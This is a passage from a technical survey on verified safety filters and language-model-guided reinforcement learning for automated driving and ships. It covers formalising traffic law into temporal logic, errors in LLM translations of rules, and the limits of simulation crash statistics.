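In VLM-CASE, a language model sets one number in the filter. A person or a language model can also write the filter's whole specification by translating a traffic law or a passenger's instruction into logic. A verifier can reject proposals that violate the specification, but if the translation is wrong, it enforces the wrong rule. If a translator turns "keep 50 m away" into "keep 5 m away", the filter approves a gap of 6 m, and its log shows no violation because violations are judged by the same formula.

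### From a German law to a formula

Under Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO), drivers must generally keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated this duty for motorways in four steps.

They first collected the legal sources, including the statute, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They then wrote a more concrete version in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. In this version, the ego vehicle must keep enough distance from vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if several of them stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the ego vehicle must restore the distance within a set time.

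In the third step, they defined predicates, which are statements that a program can evaluate as true or false from positions, speeds and a map:

- "same lane" means that the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common;
- "in front" means that the other vehicle's rear is further along the road than the ego vehicle's front;
- "recent cut-in" means that the other vehicle began to cut in within the set time;
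- "safe distance" means that the gap is at least as large as the safe-distance formula requires.

The last step combines them:

**G**(same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬ recent cut-in ⇒ safe distance)

At every step, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and has not just cut in, the ego vehicle must be at a safe distance from it. If no vehicle is ahead, the formula is automatically true.

The exception for cut-ins is reasonable, since the ego vehicle cannot prevent them, but it means that a vehicle can comply with the formula and still crash. Suppose the exception allows 3 s to restore the safe distance, and another car cuts in 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle, with both driving at 30 m/s. Under the braking limits from the earlier example, the safe distance is 42 m. If the other car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can restore the safe distance by braking at 2 m/s² for 2 s, which slows it to 26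 m/s, widens the gap to 24 m and reduces the required distance to 21.7 m. But if the other car brakes at 10 m/s² as soon as it cuts in, the ego vehicle hits it after about 2.7 s, even with full braking. The exception still applies at that point, so the crash does not violate the formula. A filter therefore needs collision avoidance as a separate requirement.

### What the law leaves open

The same sentence of law can lead to different formulas. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) formalises the distance rule without an exception for cut-ins.

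Section 4(1) also restricts braking. Maierhofer and colleagues write the rule as a ban on braking abruptly without reason, and they define three cases in which braking is allowed. With no vehicle ahead, the ego vehicle may brake up to a fixed threshold. With an obstacle ahead, it may brake harder than the obstacle does, but only by a fixed margin. It may also brake if it is too close to a vehicle ahead in its lane. Their formula treats all other braking as unnecessary. A driver who brakes hard on an empty motorway because a deer is standing on the verge has a good reason, but none of the three cases covers it.

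Esterle and colleagues had to fill several such gaps. The StVO does not define overtaking, so they followed a German court ruling that passing a vehicle counts as overtaking. A driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. Courts have set this difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used the same value for cars because they found no other. Several rules have exceptions for dense traffic, which they defined as at least eight vehicles within 20 m.

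They also found a contradiction in the StVO, which gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway right of way but requires drivers in a continuing lane to let others merge in turn where a lane ends. The StVO does not specify which rule takes priority. If a specification contains both as absolute rules, some merges leave the car with no permitted action, and the filter has to use its fallback even though nothing dangerous has happened.

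### How often human drivers break the formal rules

Esterle and colleagues applied their formulas to recordings of two busy merging areas, one in Germany and one in China. Drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time on the German road and 4% on the Chinese one. On both roads, about one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Only about 1% of the German vehicles broke the rule on merging in turn.

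These violation rates depend on how the rule is translated into a formula. Esterle and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 1 s, which adds 30 m to the safe distance at 30 m/s. They attribute their higher violation rate partly to this choice, because an earlier study left out reaction time. Without the cut-in exception, their formula also counts a driver as too close when another driver has just pulled in ahead.

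A violation rate near 100% would probably point to a mistake in the formula. A rate of 25% is harder to interpret, because the formula may be too strict or the drivers careless. Recordings alone cannot show which, but they helped Esterle and colleagues find errors in their predicates.

A filter that enforces the distance rule must be able to recover from states that already violate it, because other drivers will often put the car in such a state. Frequent violations also weaken safety proofs that assume other drivers obey the law. Wang and Althoff's prediction, for example, excludes tailgaters, but drivers in dense merging traffic often follow too closely.

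### Proved rule compliance for ships

The clearest proof that a learned policy obeys formal traffic rules is for ships. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) formalises the international rules for avoiding collisions between ships. In most encounters, one ship must give way by making a clear turn, while the other must hold its course and speed. In a head-on encounter, both must turn right.

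Their formula for a crossing encounter requires that, if the encounter persists for 60 s, the ship makes its turn within 130 s and the ships are no longer on a collision course at some point between 60 and 200 s. A state machine tracks which rule applies. For a ship that must give way, the filter starts with each sufficiently sharp turn, extends it in 40 s segments, and keeps the turns that lead to a compliant manoeuvre. The policy normally chooses among 49 combinations of acceleration and turning rate, but it can then select only from the turns the filter has kept.

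Krasowski and Althoff proved that the state machine represents the formal rules and that the actions it permits comply with them. The proof covers any length of time, but it applies only when the policy's actions are filtered. It assumes that the ship follows a simple motion model, that the open sea has no fixed obstacles, that no rule applies at the start, and that there is exactly one other ship, whose state is known without error.

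The restriction to two ships comes from the law, which does not resolve the conflict that can arise with three, when a ship may have to hold its course for one and turn away from another. Even with two ships, Krasowski and Althoff had to tune the time limits by hand so that a compliant manoeuvre would exist. They leave proving that one always exists to future work, so the guarantee of rule compliance lacks a full proof of recursive feasibility.

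The theorem also does not rule out collisions. When the filter plans to give way, it assumes that the other ship will hold its course and speed. A separate check covers everything the other ship could do in the next three minutes, and an emergency controller takes over if a collision is possible. The law requires this last-minute manoeuvre to minimise the risk of collision but does not specify how. Krasowski and Althoff therefore designed a manoeuvre and wrote the formal rule so that performing it counts as compliance. They state that they cannot verify that the manoeuvre minimises risk.

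They tested the policies on 600 constructed encounters. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Policy | Goal reached | Collisions | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 86.8% | 3.1% | 2.65 |
| No filter, reward for obeying the rules | 90.7% | 2.9% | 2.24 |
| Same reward, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Same reward, filter used in training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

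The reward for obeying the rules reduced violations by only about 15%. With the filter, there were no violations, which follows from the theorem, and no collisions, which is only a test result. The other ship held a nearly constant course in these encounters, so they did little to test the emergency controller.

Adding the filter after training nearly halved the success rate, a much larger drop than on the motorway. The ship's filter forces it into long manoeuvres, which probably led the policy into situations that were rare in training. In 49 less critical encounters from recorded traffic off the US coast, adding the filter lowered the success rate only from 84.7% to 82.4%.

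### Repairing a car's planned trajectory

*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that checks a car's planned trajectory against formalised German traffic rules and repairs it if it breaks one. The program finds the first moment of violation, then looks for the last moment before it when the car could still leave the plan and comply. A logic solver determines which predicates have to change. To satisfy the distance rule, for example, the car could restore the gap or leave the lane. Reachable sets then narrow the search, and an optimiser computes the new trajectory.

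The reachable sets are too large in places, so a trajectory inside them may still violate the rule slightly. The program checks the result once more and releases it only if it complies. This final check guarantees that every released trajectory complies, whichever planner proposed the original. The guarantee covers only the planning horizon, 3 to 5 s in the tests, and depends on the predicted motion of other vehicles. The CARLA tests used a most-likely prediction, as in SanDRA's check of traffic rules, and assumed constant acceleration for every vehicle.

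The program is not guaranteed to find a repair. In 150 recorded scenarios, it repaired 98.9% of stop-line violations and 98.5% of combined distance and speed violations, but only 75.0% of priority violations at intersections. Some failures were unavoidable because the recording began too late for any compliant trajectory. Two methods that planned a new trajectory from scratch solved only about a third of the priority cases. Repairs took 114 ms on average. The car still needs a fail-safe trajectory for cases where the program finds no repair.

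The method also ran on a research van whose ordinary planner ignored stop lines. The formal rule required the van to wait 3 s, but it waited about 5 s because processing the sensor data slowed the planning software.

### Translation by language models

Experts need a lot of time to write such formulas, so several groups have tried to automate the work. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) collected 50 rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, each with a reference formula in metric temporal logic. Prompted with two worked examples, GPT-4 translated 72.9% of the rules correctly when it worked step by step and 43.8% when it gave the formula directly. The higher figure corresponds to 35 of 48 rules, presumably because the two examples came from the 50. With so few rules, the true accuracy on similar ones could be from about 59% to 83%.

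Every formula from GPT-4 was grammatically correct, so a parser would have caught none of the mistakes. Most of the mistakes were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. One rule in the dataset applies "at roundabouts and crossroads". The "and" has to become "or" in logic, and only the GPT models inferred this. With "and", the condition would never be true, because a car can't be at both at once. The formula would then hold on every drive, and a filter could prove that a car complies with the rule even if it never gives way.

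The reference formula for this rule has problems too. It requires the car to yield to "pedestrian or bicycle", so a car might satisfy it by yielding to only one when both are present. It also exempts a car at traffic sign 205, the German give-way sign. A translation that matches the reference can therefore still misstate the traffic rule.

Manas and colleagues also removed vague wording from the rules before giving them to the language model. For example, the StVO requires drivers to keep to a speed at which they have constant control of the vehicle, and they replaced phrases like this with concrete ones such as "speed less than the maximum speed limit". A car driving just under the limit on ice satisfies the new wording even though it clearly breaks the original rule. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure much of the legal judgement that Maierhofer and colleagues put into their second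 step.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, kept the vague wording. They used 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines and asked GPT-4.1 to translate them into Prolog, a logic programming language. They compared three methods and checked every result by hand:

| Input and prompt | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Rule in a simplified, logic-like English, with 19 examples | 11 of 20 |
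| Rule in its original wording, with 19 examples | 12 of 20 |
| Original wording, four reasoning stages, no examples | 15 of 20 |

The four-stage prompt made the model identify who must do what, describe the traffic scene with its unstated facts, and then write the logic. One of the errors was again an "and" in place of an "or". All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because none represented the link between the narrow lane and the ban.

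The model often translated vague terms into equally vague predicates, such as "safe distance" with no value in metres, so the formula was faithful to the law but a car could not use it. Prolog also has no built-in way to express time, and a rule such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban.

Current models would probably make fewer logical errors than the much weaker ones used in both studies. But better logic alone does not supply a number that is missing from the law.

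### Instructions from passengers and bystanders

A lawyer has no time to check the formula for an instruction given during a drive. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) studied this problem with a small wheeled robot that accepts instructions such as "avoid the swimming pool" while it is moving. GPT-4o fills in a template with the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, and limits on speed and turning rate, instead of writing free-form logic. It prompts the user for clarification if the instruction is unclear.

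The template prevents many errors but also forces an interpretation. For example, "Be quiet around the bed" has to become a distance or a speed limit. Given 12 instructions five times each, GPT-4o produced a correct constraint in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

To find the object, the robot then uses one neural network to mark roughly where it is in the camera image and another to supply sharper outlines. A depth sensor turns the marked pixels into an area on a map. The filter simulates random control sequences over a short horizon and looks for the one with the largest safety margin. Feng and colleagues say that this method does not guarantee recursive safety, because the horizon is finite and the search is random.

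In simulation, the robot followed the instructions in 93–100% of runs, depending on the type of instruction, compared with 0–80% for a filter that checked only for collisions. It reached its goal less reliably, in 60% of runs for vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs". The simulator supplied exact positions and noise-free images, and nothing else in the scene moved.

If engineers replaced this filter with a verified one, they could prove that the robot never enters the marked area, provided its position estimate is accurate. To conclude that it never reaches the stairs, they would also need to know that the marked area contains the stairs. If the network misses the stairs, the area is empty and the robot satisfies the constraint wherever it goes. If the network marks too much, the robot may get stuck but stays safe. Calibration could at best give a statistical bound on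 the chance that the marked area is too small. A car that must stop at a red light has the same problem, because the rule is exact but the car relies on a camera network to detect whether the light is red.

Feng and colleagues note that most work on language in robotics uses it to shape rewards, and usually treats safety as a cost or leaves it out. A policy that learns to follow written constraints this way is only softly constrained, even if it interprets them correctly.

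### How to catch a wrong translation

One possible check is round-trip translation, in which a second model turns the formula back into words and a person compares the result with the law. This would expose an error such as "at a roundabout and at a crossroads", but it would miss a wrong number that sounds plausible or an undefined predicate such as "safe distance", which translates back perfectly.

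Another check is to translate a rule in several ways and compare the formulas. The three methods tested by Zin and colleagues were all correct on seven of 20 rules and all wrong on three. On the other ten, only some of the methods were correct, so comparing the formulas could have flagged these rules for an expert to review. A majority vote would have been correct on at most 14 rules, one fewer than the best single method. Comparison would help with the three rules that every method got wrong only if the methods made different errors.

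Programs can also search for formulas that are probably wrong. A model checker, which explores every state of a finite model, can detect a condition that is never true or two rules that no action can satisfy together. It can also test a driving controller written by a language model, but only against the formulas it is given. Replaying recorded traffic shows how often each rule applies and how often drivers break it. These checks can find formulas that make no sense, but they can't detect a sensible formula that expresses a different rule from the one intended.

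The remaining check is expert review. Manas and colleagues intend their translator as an assistant, arguing that correcting a formula is easier than writing one. Maierhofer and colleagues write out the concrete rule in ordinary language, which lets a lawyer judge it without reading logic. Of nine earlier formalisations of traffic rules that Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list, only two took account of court decisions and feedback from lawyers.

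For instructions given during a drive, a more practical protection is a fixed core of verified rules that no instruction can loosen. Feng and colleagues' filter does this by computing one safety margin for collisions and another for the instructions, then using the smaller, so an instruction can forbid actions but never permit a collision.

The core rules must also take priority over any instruction that conflicts with them. "Don't drop below 50 km/h" only adds a restriction, but it forbids the braking that most fail-safe trajectories depend on. If the filter gave this instruction the same priority as the core rules, the safety proof would no longer hold. The ship rules avoid this problem by ranking the emergency rule above all others. A new instruction may also be impossible to obey immediately, for example if a passenger asks for a 50 m gap when the car is 30 m behind a lorry. The filter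 then needs a recovery period, as after a cut-in, during which only the core rules are binding.

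## Simulation studies of reinforcement learning guided by language

Most researchers who combine language models with reinforcement learning use the language model to influence what the policy learns, then count crashes in a simulator. They do not translate language into constraints. LA-RL adds a planner with barrier constraints and has "safety guarantees" in its title, so it needs a closer look than the rest.

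### How a language model can guide training

A language model can supply the reward. Revolve, described earlier, has a language model write the reward function as code. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the car's speed and time to collision before and after each action, asked it for a score from 0 to 10, and combined that score with the simulator's reward. *DriveVLM-RL* compares a bird's-eye image of the scene with two sentences, "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road", and gives a higher reward when the image is closer to the first.

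A language model can also serve as an expert for the policy to imitate. Pang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making*, asked GPT-4o for the best action during training and kept the policy close to the actions it suggested. *TeLL-Drive* (2025) also uses a language model as a teacher.

A language model can also guide a policy more loosely, by giving it hints during driving. In *HCRMP* (Chen, Leng and colleagues, 2025), a language model adds 13 numbers to the policy's input, four for the type of scene and nine for the positions of critical road users. The policy still chooses the steering and throttle. In LA-RL, the language model is the backbone of the policy network.

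None of these methods yields a theorem about collisions. They only change which network the training produces, and someone would still have to verify that network. Pang and colleagues come closest to a formal condition by limiting the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between policy and expert to 0.1, on a scale where 0 means identical choices and 1 means that the two never choose the same action. But the expert can be wrong, and a policy could meet this limit by agreeing with the expert exactly in 90% of states and never in the other 10%, which might be the dangerous ones.

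Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided hallucination in only 58% of driving-related answers. They argue that a policy that only receives hints can learn to discount the bad ones. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't bound the harm from any single hint.

### How LA-RL works

Shu and colleagues used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. At each decision, the model receives a prompt with the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and its neighbours, and a small output network turns the model's output into probabilities for the three lane choices. They trained only the output networks and the last layer of the language model, using 40,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward favours speed, lane changes and overtaking, and penalises collisions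 and short times to collision.

The planner receives the lane choice and optimises acceleration and steering over the next ten steps of 0.2 s. It carries out the first step and then plans again. Two barrier functions are meant to keep the car at a distance from others:

h_ahead = gap − αv − r_ahead

h_side = sideways distance − r_side

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, α is a time and the two r terms are fixed distances. The second function applies only when a car in the next lane is close enough along the road. In the notation used earlier, λ is 0.8, so each margin may lose up to 80% of its value in a single step. Each barrier condition has its own slack variable.

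### What LA-RL's guarantee lacks

The barrier theorem requires the vehicle to start in the safe set, satisfy the barrier condition at every step, and move as the model predicts. An action that satisfies the condition must also always be available. Shu and colleagues do not prove that their planner meets these requirements, and several of its design choices make them harder to meet.

With slack, the condition does not have to hold at every step, because the planner can trade the penalty (with weights of 10 and 500) against speed and smoothness.

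With this barrier function, a safe action may not exist. The forward margin reserves a distance proportional to speed, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose α is 0.5 s, r_ahead is 5 m, the car can brake at 6 m/s², and it is driving at 30 m/s with a stationary queue 65 m ahead. After two seconds of full braking, the car has travelled 48 m and is 17 m from the queue, still moving at 18 m/s. The margin is then 17 − 9 − 5 = 3 m, so the plan satisfies the constraints throughout its two-second horizon. But the car needs another 27 m to stop. To prevent this, the planner would have to require each plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe, as a fail-safe trajectory does, but its only condition on the end of the plan is a cost that keeps the car's heading stable.

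Because the sideways constraint switches on and off, the starting condition may not hold. If the ego vehicle is halfway between two lanes when a faster car comes into range, the sideways margin may already be negative when the constraint starts to apply.

The optimisation also has no equations for how other cars will move during the next two seconds, only for the ego vehicle. The planner checks only separate instants, and at 25 m/s the car travels 5 m, a full car length, between them.

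A barrier argument holds for any policy, so adding a language model does not remove any of the assumptions the argument needs. The strongest formal statement for LA-RL as it stands covers one step of the filtered system. If a margin is nonnegative now, the slack is zero and the prediction model is correct over the next 0.2 s, that margin will be nonnegative at the next step.

### What the slack gains

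In return, LA-RL's planner can usually find a solution. In the queue example, a planner with hard constraints would soon find none, while LA-RL's would keep braking, which may not prevent the crash but makes the impact slower. In ordinary traffic, a brief constraint violation often does no harm, for example when another car cuts in and then pulls away.

Shu and colleagues tested LA-RL in highway-env on a three-lane road, with 100 runs of 60 s at each of three traffic densities. A run counts as a success if there is no collision and the planner can solve every optimisation problem.

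| System | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| PPO with an attention network | 94% | 22% | 2% |
| Deep Q-learning | 67% | 24% | 7% |
| SO-DM, planner without slack | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| DRB-FSM, planner without slack | 29% | 10% | 2% |

Shu and colleagues attribute the low success rates in the last two rows mainly to the missing slack, which left the planner unable to find a solution or slow down in time. This is reasonable, but those systems also choose their manoeuvres differently. The figures do not separate collisions from unsolvable optimisations, so part of LA-RL's lead could come from avoiding unsolvable optimisations rather than collisions.

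In a second test, with runs of 30 s on wider roads, the success rate was 97.5% with four lanes, 92.5% with five lanes and 80% with five lanes in denser traffic. A variant that Shu and colleagues call "less slack" scored 90%, 87.5% and 77.5%. The name is misleading, because they lowered the penalty on slack and so penalized violations less. The results suggest that a lower penalty makes the car less safe, as the theorem would lead one to expect. The evidence is thin, however, because all the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 runs per setting, and if so the variants differ by only three, two and one runs.

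The tests also do not show how much the language model contributes, because no variant keeps the planner and the reward but replaces the language model with an ordinary network. The lead over PPO and deep Q-learning could come largely from the planner.

### Experts and hints in simulation

Pang and colleagues, at the Beijing Institute of Technology, simulated a four-lane highway with 30 other vehicles in highway-env. The ego vehicle started in the leftmost lane and had 20 s to reach a point 500 m ahead in the rightmost lane. In randomly chosen training episodes, GPT-4o could replace the policy's action if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The trained policy then drove without GPT-4o in 50 test episodes.

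| Training method | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | 90% | 10% |
| Imitation added to the training objective | 58% | 38% |
| Stored demonstrations | 52% | 24% |
| Penalty for each intervention | 38% | 24% |
| No expert | 8% | 26% |

All the methods with an expert used the same language model, so this is a fair comparison of ways to learn from it. The best policy still had five crashes in 50 drives of at most 20 s. With so few drives, its true collision rate could be as high as about 20% at 95% confidence.

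When GPT-4o, acting as the expert, could intervene in every training episode, the policy earned more reward in training but collided in 56% of tests. Constant correction left it poorly prepared to drive alone, as also happens with policies trained behind a safety filter.

Chen and colleagues tested their hints in Town 2 of CARLA against baselines that included PPO without a language model. In overtaking manoeuvres, their policy collided in 1%, 7% and 13% of episodes as traffic grew denser, compared with 20%, 31% and 38% for PPO. In two scenarios designed to be dangerous, one with a hidden pedestrian, their policy collided in 27–39% of episodes. Removing parts of the language model's guidance increased collisions. In medium traffic in the other dangerous scenario, the full system collided in 31% of episodes, compared with 52% and 60% for versions that each lacked one of its two main components.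 Chen and colleagues do not give the number of episodes, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

### A case study that questions the benefit

Anvar and colleagues compared reinforcement learning alone, language models driving alone, and reinforcement learning with rewards scored by a language model. They used Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B, which are small enough to run on one graphics card. Each policy drove 100 episodes in each of three highway-env scenarios. The table gives results for the ordinary highway, with the learned policies trained for 50,000 steps.

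| Driver | Runs without a collision | Average speed | Lane changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 89% | 26.8 m/s | 4.5 |
| Gemma alone | 91% | 20.7 m/s | 0 |
| Qwen alone | 87% | 22.3 m/s | 0.1 |
| Reward averaged with Gemma's scores | 99% | 22.6 m/s | 1.2 |
| Reward averaged with Qwen's scores | 57% | 27.8 m/s | 7.8 |

The same method produced both the best and the worst policy in the table, depending on which language model did the scoring. The safest policies were also the slowest, although the prompts asked the models to keep to about 30 m/s when it was safe. Anvar and colleagues explain that slow driving exploits the simulator, because the other cars pull ahead and leave few vehicles near the ego vehicle to collide with.

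A fairer test of the guidance would compare policies at the same speed. One of the reward formulas, which centres Qwen's scores around zero, allows this comparison because its policies drove within 0.6 m/s of the unguided ones in all three scenarios after 50,000 steps. The guided policies avoided collisions in 80%, 79% and 74% of runs, and the unguided ones in 89%, 79% and 73%. At similar speeds, this form of guidance brought no clear gain in safety.

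### Studies from 2026

In *LLM-PPO Driver*, Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi also used highway-env and had GPT-4.1 annotate 200 recorded episodes in advance. PPO alone completed 70% of 100 test runs without a crash. Adding GPT-4.1's scores to the reward raised this to 76%, while rewarding agreement with its preferred actions raised it to 82%. The test traffic was denser than the training traffic, which makes the test more demanding than most. But if the runs are independent, the gain of 6 percentage points over PPO alone is about as large as its standard error, and the gain of 12 points is about twice its standard error. Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi also tried several strengths of guidance, and their results table gives the best settings, which tends to overstate the performance of both methods.

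In *SARAD*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) replaced the random exploration of deep Q-learning with actions suggested by a language model. They then fine-tuned a second language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict collisions. If it predicts a high risk, simple rules such as emergency braking take over. In the abstract, they present this predictor as a way to "guarantee the safety of the vehicle".

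The predictor is a classifier trained on 20,000 examples from just before crashes and 20,000 safe ones, so it can miss a danger. It is prompted to predict whether a collision will follow within two seconds. That warning can come too late, because a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs five seconds to stop.

Wu and colleagues do not report a collision rate, but their figures imply a minimum. An episode ends only with a collision or after 40 s, and episodes with the full system lasted 24.9 s on average in the second half of training. If these are simulated seconds, at least 38% of those episodes ended in a collision. With fewer collisions, the average would be higher even if every crash happened at the start of its episode. Deep Q-learning alone averaged 23.3 s, which implies at least 42%. These rates are far from a safety guarantee, although the finished policy may do better, since the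 figures come from training episodes in one run per design and some of the actions were exploratory.

*DriveVLM-RL* was tested most broadly of the group, against 11 baselines, with three training runs per method and ten test routes in CARLA. The language and vision models only shape the reward, and the trained policy drives without them. It completed 57% of routes in the town where it was trained, the highest rate of any method. Two policies trained with Revolve's reward code completed 40% of routes and had 0.6 collisions per episode.

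### What crash-free runs show

Suppose a policy fails in each independent run with probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 100 runs without a failure, the bound is 3% per run. LA-RL's 100% success rate in light traffic is therefore compatible with one failure per 33 minutes of driving. Its runs covered about 132 km in total, so the failure rate could be as high as one per 44 km. Showing a rate below the one per 800,000 km cited earlier for police-reported crashes would take 2.4 million km without a failure.

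Success rates per run also look better when runs are short. LA-RL succeeded in 98% of one-minute runs in medium traffic. If failures are equally likely in every minute, the chance of driving for an hour without a failure is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

The bound requires independent runs. A random seed fixes the starting traffic in a simulator, so if the policy and the traffic are both deterministic, reusing a seed repeats the same drive and adds no information. Training has its own seeds, and Anvar and colleagues trained each policy only once, so even a test without failures would bound the failure rate of that one network and not of the method. In the *DriveVLM-RL* tests, the success rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across three training runs.

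Choosing the best of many results weakens the bound further. Anvar and colleagues tested 36 combinations of scenario, training length, language model and reward formula, and one of them had no collisions in 100 runs. If all 36 had a true collision rate of 3% and failed independently, there would still be an 83% chance that at least one would complete 100 runs without a collision.

In highway-env, the other cars follow fixed formulas for keeping distance and changing lanes, so 3/n bounds the failure rate only among drivers who behave that way. The bound does not cover other behavior, such as a driver falling asleep.

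Most of these policies also trained on the kind of road where they were tested. Shu and colleagues trained a separate LA-RL policy for each density in the three-lane test. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the policy's average success rate fell from 57% to 5.8% when tested in four towns it had not seen, below the 14.3% of a baseline with a hand-written reward. Its collisions there were less severe than those of the two baselines, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h.

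### Which results can be compared

Comparing two methods is sound if they drove in the same test, as in most of the tables above, but comparing figures from different studies is much riskier. Two studies used VLM-RL, which rewards a policy for matching a fixed description of safe driving, as a baseline in Town 2 of CARLA. Chen and colleagues found that it collided in 33–59% of episodes, while *DriveVLM-RL* reports 0.1 collisions per episode. The studies differed in routes, traffic and training, and those differences changed the result more than most of the methods do.

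LA-RL's second test used the same road layouts, densities and duration as several earlier studies, so their results are partly comparable. LA-RL did better in all three settings than Hybrid-Driving, which combines a language model with a knowledge graph and driving rules and succeeded in 80%, 72.5% and 45% of runs. However, Shu and colleagues took the other systems' figures from earlier papers instead of running those systems again. LA-RL's results also cannot be ranked against SanDRA's 100% collision-free rate, because SanDRA's runs lasted only six seconds.

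### In defence of simulation

Simulation can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. *DriveVLM-RL* reports that when every penalty for hitting people was removed, the policy trained with VLM-RL hit more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists during training than either of the other two policies, although it was the best of the three at avoiding vehicles. VLM-RL's fixed description of danger was about cars colliding with each other, and a formal analysis of the planner would not have revealed that gap. Simulation also produced the finding that constant help from an expert leads to more crashes.

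Simulation also measures how much progress a car makes, which a safety theorem doesn't. One baseline in the *DriveVLM-RL* tests had no collisions, but its average speed was only 0.08 km/h. In LA-RL's light-traffic tests, the PPO policy with an attention network succeeded in 94% of runs by following the car ahead and almost never changing lanes. LA-RL changed lanes about four times per run and travelled 15% farther on average, though with more jerk. Engineers need such figures to choose between two designs with the same safety proof.

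A simulator shows only the failures its own traffic can produce, so a low crash count is limited evidence of safety. A high count is still informative, because a policy that crashes in 10% of drives among predictable simulated cars is unlikely to do better among real ones. Such a policy could still be useful for proposing actions that a verified filter then checks. Simulation studies would then need to measure how often the filter intervenes and whether language guidance makes interventions less frequent.

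## Tests of the assumptions in simulators and on real roads

Most safety proofs for cars with safety filters assume that the car moves as its model predicts, that its sensors detect relevant road users, and that those road users stay within stated limits. Engineers can test each assumption separately from the proof. They can test the vehicle model in a simulator with more detailed physics than the proof uses, but they need recordings or drives on real roads to check the assumptions about sensors and road users.

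### The vehicle model

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, proved a filter safe for one vehicle model and tested it on another. The proof uses a kinematic bicycle model and one stationary obstacle. The filter is itself a small neural network, but its designers calculated the weights from formulas instead of training them. It corrects only the steering, using the barrier function

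h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/r̄ − 1/r,

where r is the distance to the obstacle and r̄ the distance to keep. The angle ξ is 180° when the car points straight at the obstacle and 0° when it points directly away, and σ sets how much extra room the car needs when it is heading towards the obstacle. With r̄ = 4 m and σ = 0.48, the safe set begins at 4 m for a car driving away, 4.7 m for one passing sideways and 7.7 m for one heading straight on.

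A verification algorithm checks that a permitted steering angle exists for every direction. The theorem then guarantees, for the filtered system only, that a car starting in the safe set never comes closer than 4 m, whatever the policy does and however long the car drives.

Ferlez and colleagues trained three policies in CARLA to drive along a curved road past stationary pedestrians at a target speed of 40 km/h. The simulator supplied exact positions, so perception errors could not cause a collision. The table gives the share of 200 episodes in which the car hit a pedestrian. The last two columns cover episodes in which the pedestrians stood in slightly different places than in training.

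| How the policy trained | Filter off | Filter on | Pedestrians moved, filter off | Pedestrians moved, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pedestrians or filter | 99.5% | 0.5% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| With pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| With pedestrians and filter | 44% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The filter prevented nearly every collision, but the theorem predicts no collisions. There were also three collisions while the third policy was training with the filter on. The paper gives the length of training as both 6,000 and 60,000 episodes, so the rate was one collision per 2,000 or per 20,000 episodes. Ferlez and colleagues believe that the difference between the bicycle model and CARLA's vehicle caused these collisions.

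A calculation supports their explanation. When the car is 7.7 m from a pedestrian and pointing straight at them, the barrier condition requires it to turn its front wheels by at least 42°, out of a maximum of 45°. In the bicycle model, the car then follows a circle with a radius of 4.9 m. Following that circle at 40 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of 25 m/s², about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary tyres would slide. In the model, the wheels also turn instantly. If turning them took 0.3 s, the car would travel 3.3 m in that time.

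Two design features probably kept collisions low. The filter is designed to keep a distance of 4 m, while contact begins at 2.3 m, which leaves 1.7 m for errors. It also applies the same steering condition at every distance, so it usually turns the car away long before the car reaches the edge of the safe set.

Turning away early led to more kerb strikes. By the end of training, the policy with the filter hit the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the policy that trained among pedestrians without the filter. These strikes do not contradict the theorem, because the specification covers only the obstacle.

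Other filters, such as those of Kochdumper and colleagues and of Pek and colleagues, allow for this mismatch in the proof. But they need a value for the largest possible error, and measurements give only the largest error observed so far.

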